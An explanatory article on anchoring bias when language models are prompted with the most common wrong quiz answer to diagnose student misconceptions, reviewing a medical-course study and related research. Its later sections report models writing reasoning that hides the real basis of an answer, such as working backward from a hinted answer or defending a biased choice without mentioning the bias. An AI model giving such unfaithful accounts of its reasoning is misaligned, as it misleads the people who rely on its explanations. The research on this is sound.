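# Anchoring bias when a language model is given the most common wrong answer in its prompt

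## Quiz answers, misconceptions and anchoring

Teachers and education researchers use large language models, programs that write text in reply to written instructions, to work out why students choose wrong answers on quizzes. The instructions often include the most common wrong answer and ask the model for a false belief that could explain it. This method risks anchoring bias, because the model may build a plausible explanation around that one error and leave out false beliefs that fewer students hold. Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026), in *What Don't You Understand?*, described the bias as a limitation of their study of online medical courses. They did not measure it, so most of the evidence about its likely size comes from other tasks.

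### How two false beliefs produce one wrong answer

A multiple-choice question offers a short list of options, usually with one correct answer among them. The wrong options are distractors. Suppose a quiz asks for 50 − 23 and offers four options:

| Option | How a student could arrive at it |
|---|---|
| 27 | Correctly: borrow a ten, so that 10 − 3 = 7 and 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 33 | By taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, or by believing that 0 − 3 is 3 |
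| 37 | By borrowing a ten for the units but leaving the 5 in the tens column as it was |
| 73 | By misreading the minus sign and adding |

Two different misconceptions can lead a student to the distractor 33. One student never borrows. With 0 over 3 in the ones column, this student subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, writes 3, and then does 5 − 2 = 3. The other student usually borrows correctly but thinks that zero minus a number is that number. Their answers to this question are the same, but 52 − 27 would distinguish them. The first student writes 35, while the second gets the correct answer, 25, because the top number has no zero. A lesson on borrowing would help the first student but mostly waste the second student's time.

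Each of them has a misconception, meaning a false belief or faulty procedure that systematically leads a student to wrong answers. Brown and Van Lehn report that their group used two computer systems, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to analyse the work of thousands of students and compile an extensive list of precisely defined "bugs" in subtraction alone. Misconceptions in other subjects tend to be less mechanical. Parker and Zavala-Cerna separate factual misconceptions, such as a wrong name for an enzyme, from conceptual ones, such as a wrong idea of what causes what in a biological pathway, and they were mainly looking for the conceptual kind.

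The student who answered 73 has probably made a slip, which is a wrong answer caused by carelessness, guessing or misreading rather than a false belief. The term is narrower in student modelling, which estimates what students know from their past answers. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundational ASSIST* that a standard model in that field has separate probabilities for slips and guesses. Here a wrong guess also counts as a slip because, like a careless error, it has no false belief behind it, and a language model told to find one may well invent it.

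The distribution of answers can still help distinguish guessing from misconceptions. *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers’ Subject Matter Knowledge*, a study of American biology classes, contrasts students who hold a misconception with students who lack knowledge. The second group should choose each option about equally often, so when wrong answers cluster on one distractor, it is reasonable to suspect a shared false belief.

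The top wrong answer is the distractor that the most students chose. A minority misconception is one that fewer students hold than the most common one. It can lead to a less popular distractor or to the top wrong answer itself, where it is harder to spot. If 33 is the top wrong answer to the subtraction question, a student who wrote 37 may hold a minority misconception, but so may a student who reached 33 through the mistaken rule about zero. An explanation has forward consistency if following it step by step produces the wrong answer it is meant to explain. Checking for this can rule out a bad explanation, but both explanations of 33 pass, so the check can't show which one a given student had in mind.

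### Why teachers want the reason

Frequencies show a teacher where a class is struggling but not why, and without knowing why, the teacher can only teach the same lesson again. Worden and colleagues give an example from a mathematics platform. A question asks how many batches of a spice mix can be made with 9 cups of chili powder if each batch takes ¾ cup. The answer is 12, and one student wrote 27. If that answer is recorded only as "incorrect", the most useful information about it is lost, which is that 27 is 9 times 3. The student may have multiplied instead of dividing and dropped the 4.

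There is also evidence that it helps teachers to know which errors to expect. In *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert describe giving the same 20 multiple-choice questions on physical science to 181 middle school teachers and their 9,556 students. They also asked the teachers to predict the most common wrong answer to each question. They counted 12 questions as having a strong misconception, because at least half of the students who answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer.

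The teachers answered 82.5 percent of those 12 questions correctly but identified the most common wrong answer only 42.7 percent of the time. Students made medium gains over the year on a question when their teacher both knew the correct answer and could predict the most common wrong one, but low gains when the teacher knew only the correct answer. On the eight questions without a dominant wrong answer, knowing the correct answer was enough for a teacher's students to make gains.

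The biology study found a similar pattern among 2,749 high school students, using a finer measure. Its researchers ranked questions by the share of wrong answers that went to the most common one. Where that share was 40 percent, students of teachers who knew the correct answer did no detectably better or worse if their teacher could also predict the most common wrong answer. At the upper end of the range, students whose teachers could do both were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at the end of the year than students whose teachers knew only the correct answer.

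Neither study assigned teachers to classes at random, and teachers who can predict wrong answers may be better in other ways too. Sadler and Sonnert partly address this concern. They found that a teacher's grasp of one concept and its misconceptions seemed to have little to do with how well students learned a different concept, which would be unexpected if some teachers were just better all round. The AFT article also reports that students who did badly on a few simple reading and mathematics questions, 27 percent of the total, made no significant gain on the strong-misconception questions, whatever their teacher knew. The researchers suspected that some of these students had misread the questions or had not tried.

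The more important limit here is that the teachers only had to name an option. They weren't asked to explain it or to name the second most common wrong answer. The result is a good reason to pay attention to the most common wrong answer, and it may be part of why analysts look at that answer first, but it doesn't show how much a teacher would gain from knowing the other wrong answers.

Many students can choose neither the correct answer nor the most common wrong one. One of Sadler and Sonnert's sample questions asks what has happened to the wax of a candle that has burned away. Only 17 percent of students chose the correct answer, that it has turned into invisible gases, while 59 percent thought that all of it had melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. If everyone who got the question wrong had been guessing, each of the four wrong answers would have drawn about 21 percent, so the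 dripping wax looks like a real misconception. The other 24 percent included students who thought the wax had been destroyed (8 percent of the class) or had turned into energy (10 percent). Those are recognisable beliefs about matter, but the percentages alone can't rule out guessing.

A second sample question, about mercury heated until it becomes a gas, has no such dominant wrong answer. Twenty-six percent of students chose the most common wrong answer, that some of the mercury changes into carbon dioxide, and 36 percent chose one of the other three. Explaining only the most common wrong answer would therefore account for less than half of the errors.

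### Prompts and written reasoning

A prompt is the text a person gives to a language model. For this kind of analysis, it typically contains the question, the options, the correct answer and some record of what students chose, followed by a request for the likely misconceptions. Parker and Zavala-Cerna also included transcripts of the lectures the students had watched.

Zero-shot prompting means asking for the analysis with no worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few examples for the model to follow, such as two other quiz questions with their wrong answers and the explanations a teacher would accept.

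An analyst can also ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it lists misconceptions. This tends to improve answers to complex tasks, and it gives a teacher something to inspect. It works best when the prompt has not already supplied the answer. If it has, the written steps can turn into rationalisation, which justifies an answer that was fixed beforehand. Prompts for analysing quiz errors nearly always supply an answer of some kind, because the task is to explain a given wrong answer.

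### From a number to an answer option

"Anchoring" is a term from the psychology of human judgment. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether some quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and asked the participant to estimate it. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen it stop at 65. The number was plainly arbitrary, and paying participants for accuracy did not reduce its effect.

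An anchor can be a number that people work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time, and adjusted upwards from that partial result, but by far too little.

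Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring in general as too little adjustment from the anchor. The later selective accessibility model is closer to what people worry about with language models. As Bahník and Strack (2016) summarise it in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, the comparison with the anchor brings to mind information that agrees with the anchor, and this information is then more likely to become the basis of the estimate. Someone who has to decide whether the African share is above or below 65 percent might start by thinking of how many African countries there are. Those facts then come to mind first when the same person has to name a figure.

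The selective accessibility account may be wrong. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) states that other researchers have already falsified it, citing two papers, one of them by Bahník. The paper itself tested the older explanation, that people adjust away from an anchor step by step. If they do, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor, but four studies with 898 participants found no such effect of time. The usual format readily produced anchoring. In the first study, people who had received high numbers as hints estimated rivers to be about 1,570 kilometres longer, on average, than people with low hints did for rivers of the same average length. But anchoring vanished in the two studies that changed the format, one to a visual scale and the other to a choice between two alternatives. The effect is large in the usual format, but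 it has no agreed mechanism and seems to depend on how people give their answers.

The closest copies of these experiments with language models also use numbers. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested whether a high or low hint shifts a model's numerical guess. Parker and Zavala-Cerna use the word more loosely. Their anchor is an answer option, which may pull an explanation towards it. Non-numerical anchors have a precedent in psychology, since Röseler and colleagues mention an experiment on how people read the feelings of characters in stories, in which the anchors were meanings. But using an answer option to anchor an explanation changes the problem in two ways.

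One difference is that this anchor is informative. A number from a wheel of fortune should not influence an estimate, so any shift towards it is an error. The most common wrong answer is real evidence about the class, so the model should take it into account in its analysis. The bias lies in what the model then fails to mention.

Explanations also do not lie on a scale. The estimates 25 and 45 are twenty points apart, but there is no such distance between "takes the smaller digit from the larger" and "thinks that 0 − 3 is 3". To detect anchoring, an analyst has to compare two lists of misconceptions. The model produces one when the prompt includes the most common wrong answer, and the other in a blind condition, where it sees the question but not which wrong answer students chose.

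The analyst also needs to know each list's coverage, which is either the share of students' misconceptions that it includes or the share of students with misconceptions whom it accounts for. Suppose, generously, that every wrong answer to the candle question came from a misconception, with one misconception behind each distractor. A list that explained only the dripping wax answer would then cover 71 percent of the students with misconceptions but only one of the four misconceptions. For the mercury question, a list that explained only the top wrong answer would cover 42 percent of the students.

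## The medical course study that described the bias

Parker and Zavala-Cerna wanted to show teachers which topics their students found hardest and the misconceptions behind the difficulty. Their data came from five online courses in the biomedical sciences created by a Harvard Medical School team. Between July 2019 and December 2023, the courses had 3,802 enrolments from 2,069 first- and second-year medical students in Mexico. The courses were voluntary, and students typically took them before the matching classes at their own medical school, so their quiz answers were early attempts at new material.

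### Choosing 140 questions

Each course had about 40 short quizzes, which followed videos that usually lasted less than ten minutes. Students had two attempts at each question and saw an explanation after answering. Parker and Zavala-Cerna used only the first attempts because earlier work had found that these correlated best with students' later results, and because they expected first attempts to best indicate misconceptions.

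To find the hard topics, the researchers divided each course's students into three cohorts by date and picked the ten quizzes with the lowest average scores in each cohort. They kept a topic if it was among the ten hardest in at least two cohorts and its quiz had at least two questions. In immunology, 7 of 13 candidate quizzes met both criteria, as did all 10 in pharmacology. For immunology, they also ranked the quizzes with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. This ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking by average score.

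| Course | Enrolments | Quiz questions | Questions analysed | Rated "Excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology | 765 | 139 | 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Physiology | 783 | 85 | 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Pharmacology | 811 | 122 | 36 | no ratings |
| Genetics | 698 | 142 | 32 | no ratings |
| Biochemistry | 745 | 108 | 24 | no ratings |
| Total | 3,802 | 596 | 140 | 45 of 48 |

The filter guards well against topics that were hard for only one cohort, for example during the move to remote teaching in 2020. It is less effective at screening out individual easy questions. Parker and Zavala-Cerna selected whole quizzes by their average scores, so the model also received any easy questions in a hard quiz. They also don't mention a minimum number or share of students who had to choose the top wrong answer. On an easy question, only a handful of students might have chosen it, some of them through a careless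 slip.

The researchers looked for misconceptions only in the most frequently chosen distractors within the hard topics, because they did not want to treat every wrong answer as a misconception. They reasoned that this would isolate shared flaws in students' thinking from the effects of badly worded questions. But this definition excludes false beliefs that lead to less popular distractors, even before anyone writes a prompt.

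### What the model received

The prompt starts with general instructions. They describe the model as a helpful assistant that comes up with possible student misconceptions, and they tell it to read all the material, reason about what the most common misconceptions might be, record that reasoning, and finally list the ones it thinks most likely. Three blocks of material follow:

1. The question, its type, the answer options and the correct answer.
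2. The top wrong answer, in the form of its position in the list of options.
3. A transcript of the lecture video that goes with the question.

The prompt's closing line repeats the request for the most common misconceptions and the reasoning. The prompt has no worked examples, so it is zero-shot. The paper describes the data as including the explanation that students saw after answering, but the sample question block in its appendix has no explanation, a discrepancy that matters to anyone copying the method.

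The abstract describes the model as analysing "student response patterns", which suggests more data than it received. The courses had logged over 350,000 question attempts, but the model was given only one wrong answer per question, without how many students had chosen it or any information about the other distractors. Such a prompt would look much the same for the candle question, which had a dominant wrong answer, as for the mercury question, which had none.

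Parker and Zavala-Cerna say they sent so little partly to keep individual students' data from reaching an outside company. Percentages for every option would also have protected students' privacy, since they don't identify anyone.

The missing counts probably matter more for questions that allow many different wrong answers. About 69 percent of the courses' questions were ordinary multiple choice, but 16 percent let students tick several boxes and 8 percent took a short written answer. Five boxes can be ticked in 32 ways, only one of which is correct, and written answers can vary even more. The most common wrong answer to such questions therefore probably represents a smaller share of the class.

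Parker and Zavala-Cerna used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, mainly because it reliably produced output in a fixed format, a feature OpenAI had announced in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). Their format had two fields, a passage of reasoning followed by a list of misconceptions. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to a fairly low 0.3, and they report no repeated runs to check whether the lists changed.

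Analyzing all 140 questions cost $1.06 and used about 210,000 input tokens and 53,000 output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The output figure is probably an estimate, because it comes to exactly 380 tokens per question in every course. Even if the true figure was several times higher, the analysis would have cost only a few dollars.

### "Most common" as an instruction

The prompt specifies the "most common" misconceptions twice and the "most likely" ones once. A model that followed these instructions would leave out less common ones. The wording and the anchor therefore both narrow the output, so a short list doesn't prove anchoring. Separating the two effects would require one test that changes the wording but keeps the anchor, and another that removes only the anchor.

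The wording also makes it easy to confuse the most common misconception with the one behind the most common wrong answer, which can be different. Suppose 40 students answer 33 to the subtraction question 50 − 23, and 25 answer 37. Of the 40 who answered 33, 20 never borrow and 20 believe that 0 − 3 is 3. All 25 who answered 37 borrowed a ten but did not reduce the tens digit. The most common misconception is therefore the one behind 37, even though 33 is the more common wrong answer. A model cannot infer this from the answer 33 and a request for the most common misconceptions.

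### The checkpoint blockade question

In the paper's worked example, from the immunology course, students had to say which of four cancer or immune therapies involves giving antibodies to activate T cells, a type of immune cell. The correct answer is checkpoint blockade. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Checkpoint Inhibitors*, when proteins on T cells bind to partner proteins on other cells, including some tumour cells, the T cells receive an "off" signal. Checkpoint drugs are antibodies that block this signal, leaving the T cells free to attack.

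The most common wrong answer was tumour vaccination with neoantigens, abnormal proteins that arise from mutations in a tumour. Such a vaccine also activates T cells, but by presenting them with a target rather than by giving the patient antibodies.

The model's reasoning began with the lecture's description of checkpoint blockade, then gave three possible reasons why students had chosen vaccination. They might be unsure what antibodies do in checkpoint blockade. They might not see the difference between activating T cells with neoantigens and reactivating them by removing an inhibitory signal. Or they might be confusing using antigens to start an immune response with using antibodies to adjust one. The misconceptions it then listed included a possible confusion between direct stimulation by neoantigens and indirect activation by antibodies.

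Parker and Zavala-Cerna present this as more than detecting a memory lapse, because the explanation connects the students' error to what they had heard in the lecture. The explanation is sensible, and a teacher could plan a lesson around it. However, its forward consistency is hard to check because it identifies two things a student might confuse but not what the student believes. A student who was hazy about direct and indirect activation but knew that a neoantigen vaccine contains no antibodies would still have good reason to reject that option. The belief that vaccines work by giving people antibodies would lead directly to the wrong answer. The model's third guess comes close to this belief, but the listed misconception does not include it.

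All three guesses compare the correct answer with the top wrong answer. The question had two other distractors, and it is not hard to think of beliefs that could lead to them:

- **Vectored immunoprophylaxis.** Sanders and Ponzio (2017), in *Vectored immunoprophylaxis*, describe this as a way of engineering the production of tailored antibodies within the body. A student might choose it from a belief that antibodies generally work by activating T cells.
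- **CAR T cell therapy.** Doctors modify a patient's own T cells in a laboratory and put them back. The added receptor usually includes part of an antibody, so a student might take the treatment for an antibody drug.

These are guesses too, and very few students may have chosen either option. Even so, there could be enough of them to merit a teacher's attention. The question appears to belong to the topic of novel immune therapies, where average first-attempt scores ranged from 49 to 64 percent, depending on the quiz and cohort. If all 765 enrolled students answered, a typical question on this topic would have drawn about 300 wrong answers. A distractor that accounted for only a tenth of those would have been chosen by about 30 students.

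The reasoning does not discuss either distractor. Anchoring would produce this, but so would simply following instructions. The example doesn't show which explanation is right, because Parker and Zavala-Cerna did not run the question in a blind condition.

### Who rated the output, and on what scale

Two experts, both co-authors of the study, graded the model's work on the immunology and physiology questions. The study has only two authors, so Parker and Zavala-Cerna must have graded one course each. They could grade the work "Excellent", "Good" or "Poor", and could add a code to explain any grade below "Excellent". They gave 45 of the 48 questions "Excellent" and the other three, all in immunology, "Good".

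Forty-five out of 48 is 93.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 98 percent. The interval uses Wilson's method, which works well for small samples and for shares close to 100 percent. Although there were no "Poor" grades, their true rate could be up to about 6 percent, or eight of the 140 questions.

These intervals account only for chance, and they treat the 48 questions as independent draws from a larger pool. But the questions came from two courses, and several shared a topic. Only one person graded each course, so there is no measure of whether another expert would have agreed. Nobody rated the output for pharmacology, genetics or biochemistry. The raters knew that an AI model had written the misconceptions, and they had no set written by teachers to compare them with. The grades may still be right. Two people who know the material well found the explanations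 sensible, which is useful evidence, but weaker than the percentage suggests.

The paper is also unclear about what the percentage counts. Its discussion section describes 93.8 percent of "identified misconceptions" as excellent, but its table of ratings counts problems. The raters gave one grade per question, although the model could list several misconceptions for each.

### What an "Excellent" could not show

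The raters judged whether each misconception was plausible, scientifically accurate, clearly stated and relevant to the question and the wrong answer. Under their instructions, a good misconception had to be reasonable but could be one of several that fitted the error. Parker and Zavala-Cerna chose this standard because they wanted ideas that instructors could act on and because students reason in complicated ways. The standard is fair for that purpose, but it can't reveal omissions, because a list with one plausible misconception can get the same grade as a list with four.

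The scale may even have favoured anchored output in one respect, because an "Excellent" misconception had to address directly "the specific error highlighted by the incorrect answer choice". Raters had one code for misconceptions that seemed unconnected to the chosen wrong answer and another for those too general to explain it. All three "Good" grades carried the second code. If the model had suggested a real minority misconception behind a different distractor, a rater following these instructions would have had grounds to mark it down. A high score is therefore not evidence against anchoring, and finding what a list leaves out requires scoring its coverage.

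The raters also could not tell from their materials whether students held the proposed misconceptions. According to the instructions, they would receive the question, the answer options, a summary of the topic and the proposed misconception, but not the distribution of students' answers. The study did not check the misconceptions against students' own accounts of their thinking. An expert could therefore find a misconception plausible even if nobody in the course held it.

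Parker and Zavala-Cerna interviewed ten professors at the Mexican medical school, two for each subject. The professors largely agreed that the hard topics were the ones their own students struggled with. These interviews support the choice of topics, but they don't validate the misconceptions, because the professors were commenting on a list of topics and short descriptions.

Some of the professors' explanations suggest causes other than misconceptions. One biochemistry professor had only an hour to teach glycolysis, the pathway by which cells break down glucose. A genetics professor said that students found some topics hard because they were abstract or involved calculation. These students may simply not know the answer, rather than hold a false belief. In their introduction, Parker and Zavala-Cerna distinguish misconceptions from material that is hard because it is complex, but the prompt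 does not include this distinction.

### Errors with no misconception behind them

In their written comments, the experts described several cases where looking for a misconception may have been the wrong approach. The immunology expert noted places where students might not have read the instructions, but the model had given conceptual explanations for those errors, as the prompt required. Such an error is a slip, and teaching the concept would do little to prevent it.

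The physiology expert found problems with how some questions were presented. Bold text was missing from answer options, an earlier question that students needed for context was absent, and the correct options in a dropdown menu were obscured. These faults seem to have arisen when the questions were extracted from the learning platform. If the model received the same versions, it was explaining answers to different questions from the ones students saw. An analyst can catch such faults by comparing a few extracted questions with the originals before running the analysis.

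In their limitations section, Parker and Zavala-Cerna acknowledge that a prompt about misconceptions can miss errors caused by unclear wording or formatting. They suggest refining the rubric so that raters can separate these errors from conceptual ones. That would help with grading, but the prompt should also change, because it doesn't mention slips or tell the model that it may return an empty list.

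Neither expert saw any hallucinations (false or nonsensical statements made up by the model). The physiology expert did object to the reasoning for one question, which said students might think the carbon dioxide pressure in a bottle "returns to atmospheric levels", because the pressure had not been at atmospheric level to begin with. The misconceptions for that question were still correct, and it kept its "Excellent" rating. Parker and Zavala-Cerna take the lack of hallucinations as a sign that the lecture transcripts kept the model accurate. They may be right, but they had no run without transcripts for comparison.

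### The limitation in the authors' own terms

Parker and Zavala-Cerna write that they introduced an anchoring bias by putting the most common wrong answer in the prompt along with the transcript. They say the model may then draw on the lecture to "rationalize that specific error", and that the method may overlook other valid misconceptions, including those held by a minority of students.

The anchor gives the model a wrong answer to explain, and the lecture transcript supplies material for the explanation. The paper's second example, from physiology, shows how the two could combine. The model proposed that students believe buffers keep the concentrations of the conjugate acid and base constant. (Those concentrations actually change as a buffer limits changes in acidity.) According to the model's reasoning, the lecture's emphasis on the fact that bicarbonate does not buffer respiratory acid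 might have confused students about bicarbonate and led them to apply the idea of constant concentrations to buffers in general.

The connection is loose, because a statement about what bicarbonate can't buffer gives a student no obvious reason to think that concentrations stay constant. Yet Parker and Zavala-Cerna present the example as a strength of the method, because it ties the error to the teaching and gives instructors something to act on. That may well be a strength if the lecture did mislead students, but a model given the wrong answer and a transcript could find a sentence that seems to explain the error whether or not that sentence had misled anyone. Presumably many of the students who answered correctly had watched the same video.

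They defend the prompt on the grounds that it gives the model the context that was available to students. Students did have the lecture, but they didn't have the anchor, because the quiz listed the options without indicating which distractor would be the most popular.

As a possible remedy, the study proposes few-shot prompting with a balanced set of examples of correct reasoning and various kinds of incorrect reasoning, in the hope that this would help the model distinguish genuine misconceptions from the anchors in the prompt. This contrast between misconceptions and anchors is a little misleading, since the most common wrong answer often does come from a genuine misconception. It is harder to notice when that answer comes from two misconceptions or none, and when other distractors have misconceptions of their own.

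Parker and Zavala-Cerna did not compare the anchored prompt with a blind one, count the minority misconceptions it missed, or try the few-shot examples. At the prices they paid, a blind run of all 140 questions would have cost roughly another dollar, but comparing the two sets of lists would have taken expert time.

OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the model used in the study, on 14 January 2027, after which an exact repeat will be impossible. Outsiders would also need the quiz questions, which Parker and Zavala-Cerna have kept out of public repositories to protect the courses. The paper's appendix includes the prompts, so a teacher can still run the comparison on another quiz with a newer model, but the result may not hold for gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

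## How a supplied wrong answer turns reasoning into justification

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one. That text includes the prompt, so a wrong answer there can affect every word of the reasoning that follows.

Let Q be the question, A the answer in the prompt and R the written reasoning. A model given only the question samples its reasoning from P(R | Q), the probability distribution over passages it might write about that question. Adding the answer to the prompt changes the distribution to P(R | Q, A).

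A model that has to solve 50 − 23 will most likely start by borrowing a ten and arrive at 27. If the prompt gives 33 as the students' answer and the model has to explain it, correct borrowing is a poor start because it leads to 27. Noting that 3 is larger than 0 is a better start, because the model can then write that the student took 0 from 3 and got 33. Each step becomes more likely partly because it leads toward the supplied answer. The finished text still presents the steps first and the answer last, just as it would if the model had worked the answer out.

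*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced a model's internal computation. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model's written solution gave a cosine as 0.8 and used it to reach 4, but the internal computation started from 4 and worked backward to the 0.8 that would lead there.

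### What an ideal analyst would do with the answer

If R is a student's way of thinking, probability theory gives a rule for taking the answer into account:

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) ÷ P(A | Q)

Each way of thinking gets more weight if it is common and if it often produces the answer. The division only makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that in a large class, 12 students never borrow, 6 believe that 0 − 3 is 3, 8 borrow a ten but forget to reduce the tens digit, and 2 write 33 by accident. An analyst who knows that a student wrote 33 can rule out the 8 who forget to reduce the tens digit, because they write 37. Of the remaining 20 students, 60 percent never borrow, 30 percent have the mistaken belief about zero, and 10 percent wrote 33 by accident. An ideal analyst would report both beliefs and mention that the student may have written 33 by accident.

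A model's explanation of a wrong answer can easily be incomplete. It may describe the never-borrow path to 33 and stop there, although the belief about zero accounts for 30 percent of the students who gave that answer. The model estimates which belief is more common from its training data, which may not resemble this class. Even a perfect analysis of 33 would not explain why 8 students wrote 37.

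*Recon* (2026), a paper on predicting what users will do, points out that many explanations fit one action. If someone orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit, but only the second explains why the person didn't order water. Explanations of quiz errors can have the same flaw as the first. "The student is unsure about subtraction" fits the answers 33, 37 and 73 equally well, so it doesn't explain why the student gave one rather than another.

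### What a lecture transcript adds

When the prompt includes a lecture transcript L, the model draws from P(R | Q, A, L) and can use the lecturer's statements to reason toward the wrong answer. This may be how the model produced the explanation about buffers that Parker and Zavala-Cerna presented as a strength.

A lesson on borrowing would probably include the sentence "we can't take 3 from 0". A model that has to explain 33 could write that students heard this and subtracted 0 from 3 instead. To explain 37, it could write that the lesson spent longer on changing the 0 to 10 than on the 5. If the lesson opened with a review of addition, the model could use that to explain 73. One transcript can therefore support a plausible explanation for every distractor, even those nobody chose, so a link to the lecture is only weak evidence that an explanation is right. The link does make the explanation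 more specific, which probably makes it more convincing to a rater.

A reader can still use the transcript to check that the lecturer said the sentence the model identifies as the cause of the wrong answer. But this check doesn't help the reader choose between two explanations that both cite real sentences.

Some indirect evidence suggests that loosely constrained material leaves more room for justification. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option. The models often kept their original answer on algebra problems, but switched to the hinted option much more often on common-sense questions. An account of what students took away from a lecture is even less constrained, since no calculation can contradict it.

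### Three measures of dependence on the answer

The most direct measurements of this mechanism come from work on training data. Developers often have questions with good answers but no record of the reasoning. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, they give a model the question and the answer, have it write the missing steps, and then train another model on the result. The trained model must reason without seeing the answer, so steps that depend on the answer are poor examples. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of anchoring to measure how large this problem is.

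**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It gives rare words more weight and excludes words already in the question.

**Trajectory anchoring** is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about its next token. If the reasoning has n tokens and Rₜ is the part that comes before token t, then

trajectory anchoring = (1/n) × Σₜ ( H(p(· | Q, Rₜ)) − H(p(· | Q, A, Rₜ)) )

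Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and H is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four continuations are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 2 bits. If seeing the answer leaves two equally likely ones, the entropy falls to 1 bit, and this position contributes 1 bit to the sum. A total near zero means the answer would hardly have helped predict the text. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues measured the difference at only five points in each passage, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through.

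**Probabilistic anchoring** runs in the opposite direction. It measures how much less surprising the answer is once the model has read the reasoning, as a fraction of how surprising the answer was before.

These definitions need care when the answer is a quiz option. The question normally contains the option's wording already, so lexical anchoring would be zero by definition, however anchored the explanation was. High probabilistic anchoring would often be a good sign, because an explanation with forward consistency should let a reader predict the wrong answer. Trajectory anchoring applies best here, but it measures how much the text depends on the answer, and an explanation of 33 should depend on 33 to some extent. Measuring it also requires the model's full next-token probabilities, which analysts can get from openly released models but rarely from commercial services.

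### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues tested a simple possible remedy for anchoring, which is to instruct the model not to lean on the supplied answer. They took questions that people had asked chatbots on the comparison site LMArena and used Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, to produce reference answers. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote reasoning to connect each question with its answer. The scores below come from 5,000 examples for each instruction.

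| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The researchers rescaled each measure so that 0 is the score for reasoning the model wrote without seeing the answer (blind) and 50 is the middle of the range for the four instructions, so the scores are not percentages. On the original scale, trajectory anchoring was 2.3 for blind reasoning, 31.5 for the plain instruction and 34.7 for the instruction to hide the answer, and by far the largest difference is between blind reasoning and reasoning written after seeing the answer.

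Telling the model to hide the answer barely reduced the overlap in wording, and the model's dependence on the answer rose. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on thought suppression, in which people who try not to think of a white bear find the thought comes to mind more easily. On this account, the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. That would explain why the dependence rose, but the scores don't show whether it is the cause.

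The evidence for the rise is not very strong. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the same instruction raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.8. Peng and colleagues also report that an apparent increase on an older measure disappeared when they recalibrated it, and they have since abandoned that measure. They had two other models judge how answer-driven 500 of the passages seemed. Claude Opus 4.6 rated passages that hid the answer as slightly more answer-driven, while GPT-5.4 rated them as slightly less so. It is safe to conclude that the instruction failed to make the reasoning independent of the answer, but whether it makes the problem worse probably depends on the model.

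Planning worked better. The model first writes a skeleton, a series of steps labelled "plan", "infer", "evaluate" and so on, each with a short description that leaves out specific values. A step might read "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. Trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3, even though the answer is visible to the model at both stages. The drop was smaller on Qwen3-8B, from 49.6 to 43.4.

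These answers were good replies to chatbot users, often several sentences long, rather than students' mistakes, and the reasoning was supposed to support them. Nobody has shown that a skeleton would help a model find more misconceptions, and a skeleton for explaining an error ("name the rule the student applied, then apply it") would still be built around one wrong answer. "Do not reveal the answer" is also a different instruction from "do not let the most common wrong answer influence you". Still, the result is a reason not to rely on either kind of instruction. To find out what the model would write without the anchor, an analyst has to remove it from the prompt.

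One of the paper's side experiments came close to testing whether a visible answer narrows the range of reasoning a model produces, which is the question that matters most for minority misconceptions. For each question, the researchers generated five passages with the answer and five without it, then compared how much the passages in each group differed from one another. The results were too noisy to use. For the plain instruction, the ratio between the two groups had an interval from 10.6 to 459.5, because a few sets of passages generated without the answer were almost identical, which made the ratio very large.

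### Experiments with suggested answers

Researchers saw models argue for supplied answers well before they could measure the effect token by token. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts whose worked examples all had the correct answer in the same position, such as option A. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' written reasoning defended the chosen option without mentioning the pattern.

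Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, extended this to nine kinds of influence on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They counted how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it:

- When the user suggested the wrong option, the model chose it 23 percentage points more often.
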